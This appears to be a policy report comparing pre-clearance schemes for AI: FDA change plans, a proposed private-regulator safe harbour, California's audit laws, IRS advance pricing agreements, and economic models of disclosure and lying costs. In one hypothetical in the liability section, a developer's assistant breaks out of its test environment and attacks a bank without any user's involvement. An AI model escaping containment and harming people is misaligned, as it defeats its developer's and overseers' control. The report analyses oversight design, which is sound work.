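Sandbox protection ends with the trial, but for medical devices that use AI, the FDA can agree in advance to changes made after release. A maker may include a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell a device. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance on plans for AI software in December 2024. The plan is voluntary, but the application is required for most such devices.

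The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, the method for developing and testing each one, and the likely effects on benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that looks for lung cancer on scans might plan to retrain it every six months on images from new hospitals. The maker might promise to release an update only if the updated software finds at least 92% of the cancers in a fixed set of scans. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release an update that scores 93% without a new application, but must hold back one that scores 90%. If the original clearance covered only adults, the maker would still have to apply again to market the software for children.

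The plan is close to an advance agreement, because the agency decides now how it will treat versions of the device that don't exist yet. It has no fixed expiry date, but the maker can skip a review only while each change stays within the agreed limits. It is illegal to sell a device with significant changes outside those limits without new permission.

A change control plan also helps to keep a clearance up to date, but an update may reach patients before the agency sees its test results. The maker runs the agreed test and keeps the records, so a maker that recorded 90% as 93% could release the update immediately, and officials would learn the truth only from an inspection, an employee or a series of missed cancers. The agency can require makers to notify it when a device stops working as intended under the plan, but this also depends on their honesty.

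Frontier models would be harder to cover this way. A cancer detector performs one task and has an obvious measure of success, whereas a general-purpose model might gain an ability that nobody listed in the plan.

### Private regulators and protection from lawsuits

Public officials run all of these schemes, and most governments have few people who can examine a frontier model. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that governments license private regulators to do the work. Several regulators would compete in each field. Companies would have to choose one but could switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to develop new regulatory tools, including ones that use AI.

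Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, borrows the idea of competing regulators but makes joining voluntary. A developer that joins would have to meet its chosen regulator's published safety and security standards and pass a yearly audit. In exchange, nobody could sue it in tort (the law of wrongful injury) over harm other people caused by misusing its models.

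If a criminal used Larkfield's assistant to write malware and rob a bank, for example, the bank could not recover its losses from Larkfield. The bank could still sue Larkfield if the assistant broke out of Larkfield's test environment and attacked the bank without any customer's involvement. Laws on civil rights, consumer protection and the environment would still apply.

The safe harbour would last as long as the certification, which the private regulator could withdraw if the developer stopped meeting the standards. The safe harbour would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, so a developer that lied to its regulator would risk having to pay for the harm. The penalty for lying would therefore be roughly as large as the benefit the developer hoped to gain by it, although a victim would have to discover the deceit and prove it in court.

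Ball does not specify what a developer must disclose, because he wants private regulators to experiment with different methods. He does argue that regulators should look at the whole company, including its internal use of models and its business practices, because developers change their models almost weekly. This would also help them notice if the company had submitted one model and released another.

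He defends the safe harbour by comparing AI to electricity and telephones. Someone who loses money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks AI will become a similarly basic technology with even more possible misuses. He also objects to letting judges and juries without expertise set the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time. He thinks a single bad ruling could set American companies back in their competition with China.

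The comparison is weaker than it looks because, unlike a telephone company, an AI developer trains its system to hold conversations and decides what it learns and which requests it refuses. The threat of lawsuits gives the developer a reason to make those decisions carefully. Ball would replace that threat with the private regulator's standards, so if the standards were poor, victims would lose their claims without gaining any safety. His outline includes no fund to compensate them.

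Ball also offers weaker versions of the safe harbour. It could cover only harm below a certain level, such as $500 million in property damage. Courts could instead presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, either above that level or for all claims. Ball accepts that some companies might not join if the protection were this limited.

### What California enacted

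California's SB 813 at first resembled Ball's proposal. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that the version of March 26, 2025 gave developers civil immunity for harm from AI that a private body had certified. By May 1, legislators had weakened this to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

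The bill then stalled in committee, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). When it returned in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption, and none of the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) restores protection that strong.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), retains one sentence on lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A court can therefore consider the audit but does not have to decide in the developer's favour because of it.

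If Larkfield had a certificate and the robbed bank sued, Larkfield's protection would depend heavily on which version of the law applied. Under the bill of March 2025, it could have relied on immunity. Under the May version, the court would have presumed that Larkfield had been careful, and the bank would have had to overcome that presumption. Under the enacted law, the audit is one piece of evidence among many, and the law does not specify which side it favours. It might even help the bank, for example if the auditor's report listed a weakness that Larkfield never fixed.

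SB 813 is therefore not a safe harbour in the strict sense, although commentators have described an audit under it as a way to reduce liability. Under the law, failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make a company liable, but this also applies to companies that skip the audit.

SB 813 lets any developer hire an independent verification organization but does not list what the developer must show it. The law deals mainly with the verifiers, who must apply to the state's Government Operations Agency and describe their qualifications and methods. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the application requirements and the criteria for choosing verifiers, so the law may have little practical effect before then.

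The companion law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors and gives developers no legal protection. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register with the agency. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor's report must include the results, the evidence for them, any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety rules. The auditor must also describe any material gaps in its information or access. If Larkfield refused to hand over the records of its thirty-five worst test runs, a careful auditor would have to report the gap.

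However, that report goes to the company that paid for it, and the law does not require the auditor to send a copy to the state. The auditor must keep its supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help an investigator or a court, but officials cannot act on a gap if they never see the report that reveals it.

Both laws also lack a provision for developers that deceive their auditors. Under SB 813, the agency must consider material misrepresentations when it decides whether to suspend a verifier, but only those in the verifier's own application, reports or disclosures. AB 1405 allows the agency to remove an auditor from the register and refer it to the Attorney General for violations. A developer that fooled an honest auditor would face none of these penalties, though it might have broken some other law. A court that learned of the deception would probably disregard the audit.

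### Shopping for a lenient certifier

Developers who choose and pay their certifiers have a reason to pick the one that asks the fewest questions. Certifiers know they may lose business to more lenient rivals if they fail too many applicants, so competition could lower standards until the certificate means very little.

Under Ball's main safeguard, the government could revoke the licence of a negligent certifier, and every company it had certified would lose its safe harbour. A careful developer would therefore want to avoid a certifier known for leniency, because another client's misconduct could end the developer's own protection.

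This should work on developers that can choose their certifier. Suppose a full safe harbour would cover all of the $5 million in damages that the safe company in the first section expected. If a lenient certifier would save the company $500,000 in compliance work, the company should choose it over a stricter one only if the chance of losing protection is below 10%.

The risky company, by contrast, expects $100 million in damages and would be turned away by a strict certifier, so it must choose between a lenient certificate and none. Even if the lenient certifier had a 50% chance of losing its licence before any claim arose, the certificate would still be worth an expected $50 million. The threat of losing protection cannot deter the company, because it has no other way to get it.

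Safe developers might then gather at strict certifiers and risky ones at lenient ones, so the government would at least know where to look. The licensing body would not have to wait for an accident, because Ball gives it the power to investigate certifiers and the companies they certify, and requires it to audit and relicense certifiers periodically. But Ball does not say whether revoking a certifier's license after an accident would remove protection for harm that had already happened. If it did not, and no court found the developer reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, the company that caused the accident could keep its protection for that accident while the certifier's other clients lost theirs for the future.

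A certifier's licence also becomes harder to revoke as the certifier grows. If one firm certified three of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, so officials would be under great pressure not to do it. Ball calls the power to revoke a "blunt instrument" and wants officials to use it only for serious misconduct. A certifier that was only slightly too lenient could then be fairly confident of keeping its licence. Its clients could not easily monitor it either, because they would not normally see one another's files.

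California relies more on independence rules. A verification organization may charge market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result of its assessment. Under AB 1405, auditors may not assess their own work, and nobody may help audit a company where they held a relevant job in the previous 12 months. Auditors also may not punish employees who report them for breaking these rules.

These rules prevent an auditor from selling a favourable result outright, but a developer can still choose which auditor to hire next year. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an auditor that lost one as a client might lose a large part of its income. Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred an auditor from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the enacted version forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

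California's weaker legal benefit provides some protection against lenient audits. Under the original immunity, a lenient body's certificate would have protected a developer as much as a strict body's. Now a court can ask who carried out the audit, what they saw and how hard they looked. A lenient audit may therefore help a developer little in court, so a developer that expects lawsuits has a reason to pay for a credible one. But a safe developer also gets less in return for opening its files, so it may not hire a verifier at all.

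Changing who pays evaluators would address the problem more directly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a framework Anthropic published in June 2026 suggests government funding or a common pool so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. A pool would remove much of the pressure to please clients, especially if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator.

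Even if audits were compulsory, a developer could still look for a lenient auditor. SB 315, a bill Illinois legislators passed in 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. It also gives the state's Attorney General access to the reports, which would make leniency easier to spot. Under the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, licensed verifiers' results would go to a federal center that could discipline the verifiers or refer a case for prosecution. California's voluntary laws contain no similar duty to share audit results with officials.

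| Scheme | Benefit to the developer | Required disclosure | Consequence of a false disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandbox | No administrative fines during the trial; an exit report that can speed up later assessment | The system, a test plan and results under supervision | Probable loss of protection from fines, plus any separate fine for false information |
| Utah agreement | Reduced fines or time to correct violations, for up to 12 months and one extension | Skills, finances, risks and a monitoring plan; immediate reports of harm | Possible removal and a return to ordinary penalties |
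| Texas sandbox | No state charges or fines under waived laws, for up to 36 months | The system, its likely effects and a plan to limit harm; quarterly reports | No specific ground for removal; officials can act if the falsehood breaks an unwaived law or hides an undue risk |
| FDA change control plan | Planned updates without a new application | Expected changes, test methods and likely effects | Possible enforcement action, including against the sale of the device |
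| Ball's proposal | No tort liability for misuse by others while certified | Whatever the private regulator requires, with a yearly audit | Loss of the safe harbour for deceitful conduct |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | A court may consider the audit as evidence | No fixed list for developers; auditors must record material gaps in access | None specified for the developer; a court may disregard the audit |

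## How do advance agreements in taxation deal with false information?

The United States has offered advance pricing agreements (APAs) to multinational companies since 1991. APAs cover transfer prices, the prices that companies in the same group charge one another. The APA rules on false information are far more detailed than anything in the Californian or Texan laws on AI.

Suppose a foreign manufacturer sells a device in the United States through a subsidiary, which charges customers $12. If the subsidiary pays its parent $9 per device, it keeps $3 before other costs, and the United States can tax that profit. If it pays $11.50, it keeps only 50 cents, and the other $2.50 goes to the parent's country. If taxes are lower there, the manufacturer gains by overcharging its subsidiary.

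The law requires an arm's-length price, the price unrelated companies would have agreed on. Givati (2009), in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty*, points out that comparable sales between unrelated companies are often scarce, so companies and tax authorities frequently disagree. The drug company GlaxoSmithKline settled one such dispute for $3.4 billion.

An APA avoids the dispute by settling the method beforehand. In *Global View*, Misey gives the example of a distributor that agrees with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to report a cost of between $9 and $10 for its goods. As long as the distributor does so and its business does not materially change, the IRS will not adjust the price or impose a penalty.

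### From the first meeting to a signed agreement

Under the IRS's *Procedures for Advance Pricing Agreements* (2015), which still apply, a company can first consult officials anonymously. In harder cases, such as those involving a business restructuring, it usually has to identify itself and submit a memorandum before it applies. Nothing officials say at this stage binds the IRS. Officials also refuse to give a view on a transaction that a company is only considering, which makes it harder for companies to test aggressive schemes on them.

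The company then files its application and pays a fee of $121,600 for a new agreement or $65,900 for a renewal, according to the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-1* (2026). The application explains what each company in the group does, which assets it uses and which risks it bears. The applicant attaches contracts between the companies, three years of tax returns and accounts, and a draft of the agreement it wants.

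The applicant must also show how it chose the independent companies whose prices or profits serve as the benchmark. It reports how many candidates it accepted and rejected at each stage, and why. This makes it harder to submit only the best results, as Larkfield did with its safety tests. A company could still run several searches and report only one, but it would then be hiding entire searches rather than individual results.

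An officer of the company who personally knows the facts must declare, under penalties of perjury, that to the best of their knowledge the application is true and contains all the relevant facts. An outside adviser cannot sign instead. The company must also promptly correct any material error it finds later. Executive Order 14409 requires neither a declaration nor corrections.

A team of IRS specialists then questions the company and negotiates the terms. The IRS prefers bilateral agreements, in which the other country's tax authority takes part, because they reduce the risk that both countries will tax the same profit. They also make some lies harder to tell, such as telling each government that the valuable work happens elsewhere, because a company generally has to give each authority whatever it gives the other.

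The company can withdraw at any time before it signs. If it does, neither side can use the other's proposals and arguments as admissions in a dispute over the same years. The company can therefore suggest a generous compromise without weakening its position in court. The protection does not cover statements of fact, including what the company has disclosed about its business.

### Critical assumptions and annual reports

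An application should normally cover at least five future years, and the agreements signed in 2025 covered six years on average. A company's business can change a lot in that time, so each agreement lists critical assumptions, which are facts that must remain true for the pricing method to stay reliable. These assumptions can concern the company, another company, an industry or the wider economy.

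The model agreement in the IRS's *Bulletin No. 2026–16* (2026) contains one standard assumption, that the company's activities, risks, assets and accounting methods will remain materially the same as in its application. A change in profits alone does not violate this assumption. The American distributor could have a terrible year and keep its agreement, but if it began manufacturing the devices, it would probably lose the agreement or have to renegotiate it.

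Every year the company reports, again under penalties of perjury, on whether it has kept to the agreement. It must disclose any failed assumption and any earlier information that has turned out to be false. The model agreement also requires an independent accountant's opinion on the company's financial statements. If the company learns that an annual report was materially wrong or incomplete, it has 45 days to amend the report.

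Under the IRS procedure, officials will not reopen the choice of pricing method, but they can check whether the company followed it, whether its annual reports were accurate, and whether its data and calculations were correct. Misey therefore overstates the protection in saying that the IRS will not audit the pricing of a distributor that stays within the agreed range.

The median agreement completed in 2025 took 41.6 months, up from 33.5 months in 2024, according to Orbitax's *U.S. IRS Releases APA Report Showing Increase in APA Applications*. Companies filed 178 applications in 2025 and completed 110 agreements, and 622 applications were pending at the end of the year. EY's *Annual APA report for 2025 indicates significant APA demand* (2026) suggests that staffing and budget cuts reduced the number of agreements completed. At the end of the year the IRS had 108 people working on these cases,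 including 30 economists. A five-year agreement could be nearly over by the time the parties sign it, so officials try to leave at least three years to run and may require a longer term.

### Revision, cancellation and revocation

The IRS can respond to an error in several ways, and the response determines how far back the consequences reach.

| Response | When the IRS can use it | When it takes effect |
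|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | The company misapplied the method or used wrong data | For the tax year in question; the agreement continues |
| Revision | Both sides agree to change the terms, which they may do to avoid cancellation or revocation | When both sides sign |
| Cancellation | Misrepresentation; a mistake about a material fact or failure to state one; a late annual report; lack of good-faith compliance; a failed critical assumption; a material change in the law | Generally from the start of the tax year to which the problem relates |
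| Revocation | Fraud, malfeasance or disregard of the rules | From the first day of the first year that the agreement covers |

The IRS can cancel an agreement even over an honest mistake if the mistake concerns a material fact, which the IRS describes as one that could reasonably have led to an agreement with significantly different terms. A company that acted in good faith and had reasonable cause can ask officials to waive the cancellation. To keep the agreement, it must accept all the adjustments they propose to correct the error and pay the tax it should have paid.

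This gives a careful company a reason to report its own mistakes. If every error ended the agreement, a company that found one might do better to say nothing and hope no auditor noticed.

If a critical assumption fails, officials must cancel the agreement unless both sides revise it, even if nobody was at fault. They have more discretion in cases of misrepresentation, where they "may" cancel. Cancellation is required after a failed assumption because the agreed method was reliable only under facts that no longer hold. It normally takes effect from the start of the year in which the assumption failed, so the company keeps the benefit of the agreement for earlier years.

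Officials can revoke an agreement for deceit in the original application, a later submission or an annual report. If a company applied honestly but lied in its fourth annual report, revocation could remove its protection for the first three years too. Cancellation would generally take effect only from the fourth year.

The IRS rarely revokes or cancels an agreement. Companies completed 2,676 agreements from 1991 to 2025, and the IRS revoked or cancelled 11. Companies may be honest, or officials may prefer to revise agreements or may miss much of the deceit. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, because they combine revocations with cancellations, and cases of deceit with changes in the business. The program has run for decades with almost no use of its strongest sanctions, but the figures don't show whether those sanctions keep companies honest.

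### Why losing the agreement can cost more than a fine

Suppose a company gets a six-year agreement by lying about what its American subsidiary does, and saves $10 million in tax each year. The IRS discovers the lie just after the sixth year. If the only penalty were a $15 million fine, the company would still be $45 million ahead. If officials could only end the agreement from that day on, the company would keep the whole $60 million.

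Revocation cancels the agreement from its first day, so the company owes the $60 million, normally with interest. Because the amount owed rises with the tax avoided through false information, lawmakers do not have to guess in advance how large a fine is needed. The company also faces tax penalties. Givati notes that the civil penalty for fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax, which would add $45 million.

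After revoking an APA, the IRS can also deny the company credit for taxes it paid abroad and refuse to help it seek relief under a tax treaty. The company might then pay full tax in two countries on the same profit, which is one of the outcomes companies seek an APA to avoid.

A large retroactive bill deters lying only if the lie is likely to be detected. If a company only had to repay the tax when caught, a 50% chance of escaping detection would still give it an expected gain of $30 million. The fraud penalty cuts that to $7.5 million. In this example, lying becomes unprofitable only when the chance of detection exceeds about 57%, ignoring interest, double taxation and any criminal prosecution. The annual reports and audits therefore matter as much as the power to revoke the agreement.

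### Why few companies apply

The IMF's *Should Taxpayers Be Able to Obtain Binding Advance Rulings?* (2004) explains that taxpayers generally request advance rulings to be certain how the authority will tax a planned transaction. The IRS published only about 1,300 private rulings a year between 2002 and 2006, though the many ambiguities in tax law should make demand high. Givati found that companies also made little use of advance pricing agreements (APAs).

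Givati argues that cost explains only part of this, since a company with an uncertain tax position usually pays for legal advice anyway. The larger problem is that an application draws the IRS's attention to the issue. When Givati wrote, the IRS audited only about 1% of tax returns, but it looks at every application. Some large companies were audited almost every year, but without an application, even they could hope that an auditor would overlook a particular question.

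A company that requests a ruling also gets a more expert examiner, because specialists in the national office handle rulings while local offices conduct audits. An inexperienced auditor may make mistakes for or against the company, which can appeal the ones that hurt it and stay quiet about the rest.

Another of Givati's reasons applies more clearly to rulings than to APAs. The IRS publishes its rulings with the taxpayer's name removed, and other taxpayers then ask for the same treatment, so officials have a reason to be strict. APAs are confidential, so a generous one should prompt fewer such requests.

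A simple inequality combines the risk of attention with the cost of applying, though it is not Givati's. Let *T* be the tax in dispute and *a* the chance that an ordinary audit would find the issue and make the company pay. Let *q* be the chance that the company would have to pay if it applied, and *c* the cost of applying. The company should apply only if certainty is worth more to it than (*q* − *a*)*T* + *c*.

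If $10 million is in dispute, *a* is 20%, *q* is 60% and applying costs $500,000, certainty would have to be worth more than $4.5 million for a company to apply. If better audits raised *a* to 50%, that figure would fall to $1.5 million. An authority can therefore make a voluntary scheme more attractive by more closely inspecting companies that stay outside it.

Givati also gives a formal example of how a company can do better by giving up the chance to back out. A deal would earn $100,000 before tax, and the tax on it is either $20,000 or $80,000. There is an 80% chance that a court would choose the higher figure, so a company that went to court would expect to pay $68,000 and keep $32,000. The company could instead make a different deal that leaves it $40,000 after tax.

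If the company asks for a ruling and the IRS demands $80,000, it will switch to the other deal, because $40,000 is more than the $32,000 it could expect from a court. Officials can therefore be strict without risking an appeal. But if the company has already made the first deal, accepting the demand would leave it only $20,000, less than it could expect from a court, so its threat to appeal is believable. Officials who fear that the court might set a costly precedent may then accept the lower tax.

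Givati finds two reasons to apply, but thinks they are usually weaker than the reasons not to. An applicant can threaten to drop a deal that would have brought in some tax. Applying also avoids penalties, but companies rarely face these for merely choosing a favourable reading of an unclear law. Both the 75% penalty for fraud and the 20% penalty for lesser faults have exceptions for reasonable cause and good faith.

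That argument concerns uncertain law, not false facts, so it explains why companies don't apply better than it explains why applicants tell the truth. Givati also expected no significant growth in applications for APAs, but there were 178 in 2025, compared with an average of about 122 a year from 2000 to 2024. The forecast therefore looks too pessimistic, although the numbers remain small. A likely reason for the growth is protection from double taxation, which a ruling from one country cannot guarantee. All but 23 of the 2025 applications involved at least one other government.

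### When the authority is too generous

An advance agreement can also fail when the company tells the truth. In 2016 the European Commission decided that Ireland had given Apple illegal state aid, meaning public support that unfairly favours particular companies. Two Apple companies registered in Ireland had recorded the profits from sales in many countries. In 1991 and 2007, Irish officials issued rulings that accepted a method of assigning most of those profits to "head offices" outside Ireland. The Commission found that these offices had no employees or premises, so almost none of the profit was taxable anywhere.

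The Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, plus interest. Ireland and Apple challenged the order. A lower EU court annulled it in 2020, but the Court of Justice reinstated it in September 2024. The case concerned the method that Ireland had accepted, not a finding that Apple had deceived anyone. Penalties for false information would not have helped, because Ireland itself had agreed to the result and defended it in court.

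The Apple rulings were unilateral, so no other tax authority had to approve them. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, asks whether publishing such rulings would be enough to prevent abuse or whether governments should abolish them. It considers the risks much smaller when two or more countries negotiate an agreement. A second authority that could lose revenue has a reason to object to a generous deal.

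Apple also had to pay even though it had relied on rulings from the proper authority. An advance agreement gives a company certainty only if the authority had the power to make it. A court or a higher level of government might likewise refuse to honour a generous clearance that a state had offered an AI developer.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

None of these works on tax compares APAs with the clearance of AI systems, so any lesson for AI is an extrapolation. Critical assumptions seem to be the easiest part of an APA to copy. If Larkfield's clearance had listed the assistant's lack of internet access as a critical assumption, the clearance would have ended when the update added a web browser, unless officials agreed to new terms. Officials would not have had to prove that Larkfield meant to deceive them.

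A declaration under penalties of perjury would also work well for AI pre-clearance if it covered what the developer did and found. An officer can swear that Larkfield submitted all forty test results, but not that the assistant will never write working malware.

Checking the facts afterwards would be harder with AI than with tax. Business transactions leave contracts, invoices and accounts, which an auditor can use years later to work out what a subsidiary did. No such record exists of everything a model can do. If Larkfield never tested its assistant for a certain ability, its files will not show whether the assistant had it, and if Larkfield has deleted that version, nobody can test it now. An AI scheme could require developers to keep every version they submit or release, along with the test logs, much as an APA requires a company to keep its books. Investigators could then rerun old tests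 and try new ones, but they could still miss an ability that nobody thought to look for.

An AI clearance would also need a faster timetable. A developer that changes its model every few weeks could not wait 41.6 months for an answer, and an annual report would arrive after the model had changed many times. Officials would need notice of important changes as they happened.

Givati's argument about attention applies only partly to AI. Anyone can test a model once it is on sale, so a developer that doesn't apply for clearance cannot hide its product the way a company can hope to hide one line of a tax return. The developer can still hide internal incidents and discarded test results, and applying would expose it to questions about both. A developer with embarrassing incidents or results may therefore choose not to apply, even if its model would pass.

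The greatest difference between tax agreements and AI clearances is how much harm revoking them can repair. When a company underpays tax, the government can recover the money later with interest. Revoking an AI clearance retroactively could restore victims' right to sue, which would seriously threaten a developer whose clearance had protected it from $500 million in damages. But if the developer were worth only $100 million, victims would bear most of the loss, and no payment could undo deaths or recall a model that users had already copied. A tax authority can accept a company's account of the facts now and audit it in three years, but an authority that clears a model capable of such harm has to do much more of its checking before release.

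## When does the cost of disclosure deter a false application?

The fee and the long wait for an American APA discourage companies from applying, but they are the same for a company that plans to lie as for an honest one. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when a cost deters dishonest people in particular, mostly by looking at sellers and job applicants. In the simplest case, disclosure is free and nobody can lie.

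### When silence is bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples, but they can't look inside before they pay. The seller knows the number and can print it on the label, print something vaguer such as "at least three apples", or print nothing. He can't print a false number, because buyers can count the apples afterwards for free and hold him to the label.

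Suppose the seller promises at least six apples on the label. A buyer reasons that a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more, so the box must hold exactly six. By the same reasoning, the buyer assumes a box without a label is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so he prints the true number.

Paul Milgrom made a similar argument in 1981. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) explains it using a group of firms. The firm with the best news discloses it. The audience then knows that every silent firm has worse news, so the firm with the second-best news discloses too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unravelling.

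If pre-clearance worked this way, officials would need few powers and no penalties. Every developer except the one with the most dangerous system would apply and report its exact results, and officials could assume the worst about any developer that did not apply.

The argument covers only claims that someone can easily check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. "Our assistant is safe" is like the doctor's claim, while "Our assistant refused 99% of these 5,000 requests" is closer to the diamond's weight, as long as officials have the requests and can run them again.

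Unravelling also depends on the audience being suspicious of missing information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, found in laboratory experiments that people were not suspicious enough, so those with information did not always share it. Trained officials might do better than the people in these experiments, but a customer who notices that a product has no certificate may not take that as a bad sign.

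Silence can also have an innocent explanation. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes produce no clear result. Sellers announce good results and keep quiet about bad ones, so buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller's result was bad or inconclusive. An AI developer could easily use this excuse, since safety tests often leave doubt about what a system can do. The CLS Blue Sky Blog adds the case of a firm that doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. A developer whose system is very good at hacking, for example, may not know whether officials would want to use it or restrict it.

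### When disclosure has a price

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia studied what happens when disclosure has a fixed cost. Managers disclose their news if it is good enough and otherwise stay silent. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises the main result, which is that the higher the cost, the better the news has to be before a manager will disclose it.

Grossman's apple example shows why. Suppose that each apple is worth $1, that a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from zero to 100, and that a seller must now pay $10 to certify the number. If sellers with fewer than 20 apples stay silent, an unlabelled box holds about ten on average and sells for $10. A seller with 15 apples would keep only $5 after certifying, so he stays silent and gets $10. A seller with 30 would keep $20, so he certifies. If the certificate cost $30, only sellers with more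 than 60 apples would buy it, and if it cost $50, no seller would.

When a certificate costs $30, an unlabelled box may hold as many as 60 apples, so buyers can no longer conclude that it is empty. Officials would have the same difficulty with a developer that did not apply. Its system might be dangerous, or it might be fairly safe and the company might find the application too expensive.

Verrecchia found in later work that managers disclose more when their information is more precise. Richardson explains that this is because withholding precise information harms a firm more. An authority that can't make applications cheaper might therefore attract more of them by making its tests more reliable.

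In the apple market, the cost of a certificate keeps out the sellers with the worst boxes, and an authority would want an application fee to do the same. But this works only because nobody can lie. If a seller with five apples could get a certificate for 100 apples, he would pay the same $10 as an honest seller and keep $90.

### Why the cost must weigh more on the liar

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence asks when an employer can learn anything from a costly qualification. In his example, education teaches nothing useful. Less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2, whatever their schooling. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 in money and effort, and the more productive workers half as much.

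The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. If the level is 1.5 units, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so it isn't worthwhile. A more productive worker gains the same amount after spending only 0.75, and therefore gets the education. At any level between 1 and 2 units, all of the more productive workers and none of the less productive ones will reach it.

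If education cost all workers the same regardless of their productivity, either everyone would get the qualification or no one would, and the employer would learn nothing from it. Spence therefore calls it a critical assumption that the signal costs less for more productive people. Similarly, applying for pre-clearance must cost the developer of a safe system less than it costs a developer who lies, or bring the developer of the safe system greater benefits.

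In the same example, an employer who asks for too much hurts only the more productive workers. Raising the required level from 1.1 units to 1.9 cuts what each of them keeps from 1.45 to 1.05, while the less productive workers still earn 1 and the employer learns nothing new. If the two groups were equally large and nobody could signal, every worker would earn 1.5, so in that case even the more productive workers would be better off. Likewise, an authority that adds paperwork when risky developers are already staying away burdens only the safe ones.

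A cost that is the same for everyone, which economists call "burned money", can still separate applicants if they value the reward differently. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) cites a model by Austen-Smith and Banks in which people who can burn enough money reveal what they know. In pre-clearance, such a cost would select the developers that want clearance most. If those were the safe ones, a high fee could deter false applications by itself. But when a safe harbour is worth $2.5 million to a safe company and $50 million to a risky one, any fee high enough to deter the risky company also deters the safe one.

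### What it costs to lie

Kartik's own model is about costs that depend on the lie. These costs can come from audits that lead to penalties, the work of falsifying accounts, or people's dislike of lying. Kartik et al. (2007) similarly list fabrication costs, legal penalties and moral constraints.

If the model were applied to safety, each company would have a true score between 0 and 1 and could report any score. The cost of a lie would rise with its size, at an increasing rate. Kartik finds that almost every company exaggerates, but officials expect this and mark the reports down. A company that reported its true score would look worse than it was, so even companies that would rather be honest have to exaggerate.

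The equations in Kartik's main example show that what officials learn depends heavily on the cost of lying. Suppose that all scores are equally common and every company wants to look as safe as possible, which corresponds to a bias of 1 in the model. If the intensity of the lying cost is 10, a company with a true score of 0.5 reports about 0.6, and officials correctly infer 0.5. Companies with true scores above about 0.84 all report a perfect 1, so officials can't tell them apart. If the intensity falls to 1, officials can work out the true scores of only about the lowest-scoring 9% of companies. At 0.75 or below, every company reports a 1 and officials learn nothing from the reports.

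Companies bunch at 1 because the scale ends there. Kartik et al. showed that on a scale with no upper limit, even a small cost of lying can be enough for every company to reveal its true score. A refusal rate cannot exceed 100%, so officials would learn the least from reports near the top, which is probably where they would set a pass mark. Developers of very safe systems would have more room to distinguish themselves on an open-ended measure, such as the hours expert attackers need to defeat the safeguards.

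The temptation to lie also depends on how sharply the reward rises with the reported result. Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, study contracts in which one party has an uncertain income and can falsify it at a cost, such as a farmer who owes an investor part of each harvest and can pay to hide some grain. For many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that leaves the farmer no reason to hide grain sets a fixed payment after poor harvests. After better harvests, the payment rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar of grain, so hiding a sack saves the farmer less than the sack is worth.

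A single pass mark can make a false application profitable for a developer just below it. Suppose protection worth $10 million depends on a refusal rate of 95%, and falsifying the rate costs $1 million for each percentage point. A developer at 94% can spend $1 million to gain $10 million. If the value of protection instead rose by $500,000 for each point between 75% and 95%, the same lie would cost $1 million and gain only $500,000. But systems the authority would otherwise have refused would then get partial protection.

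Lacker and Weinberg find that the best contract sometimes allows falsification. A contract that removes all temptation to falsify gives the farmer less help in a bad year, so it may not be worth having. Similarly, an authority might tolerate small exaggerations, if it can account for them, rather than weaken a scheme's rewards until no one has a reason to exaggerate.

### Two conditions for separating applicants

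None of these papers deals with AI pre-clearance. The following example is not taken from them, and its figures, in millions of dollars, are invented. Let *B* be the value of clearance to a developer and *c* the disclosure cost, which every applicant pays. A developer with a risky system must also pay a falsification cost, *k*, to make it look safe. The authority detects a lie with probability *p* and wrongly accuses an honest developer with probability *q*. In either case, the accused developer loses the whole value of its clearance and pays a fine, *F*. A developer that does not apply gets 0.

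A liar receives *B* only if the authority fails to detect the lie, so it stays out if

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pF* − *c* − *k* ≤ 0.

An honest developer with a safe system keeps its clearance unless there is a false alarm, so it applies if

(1 − *q*)*B* − *qF* − *c* ≥ 0.

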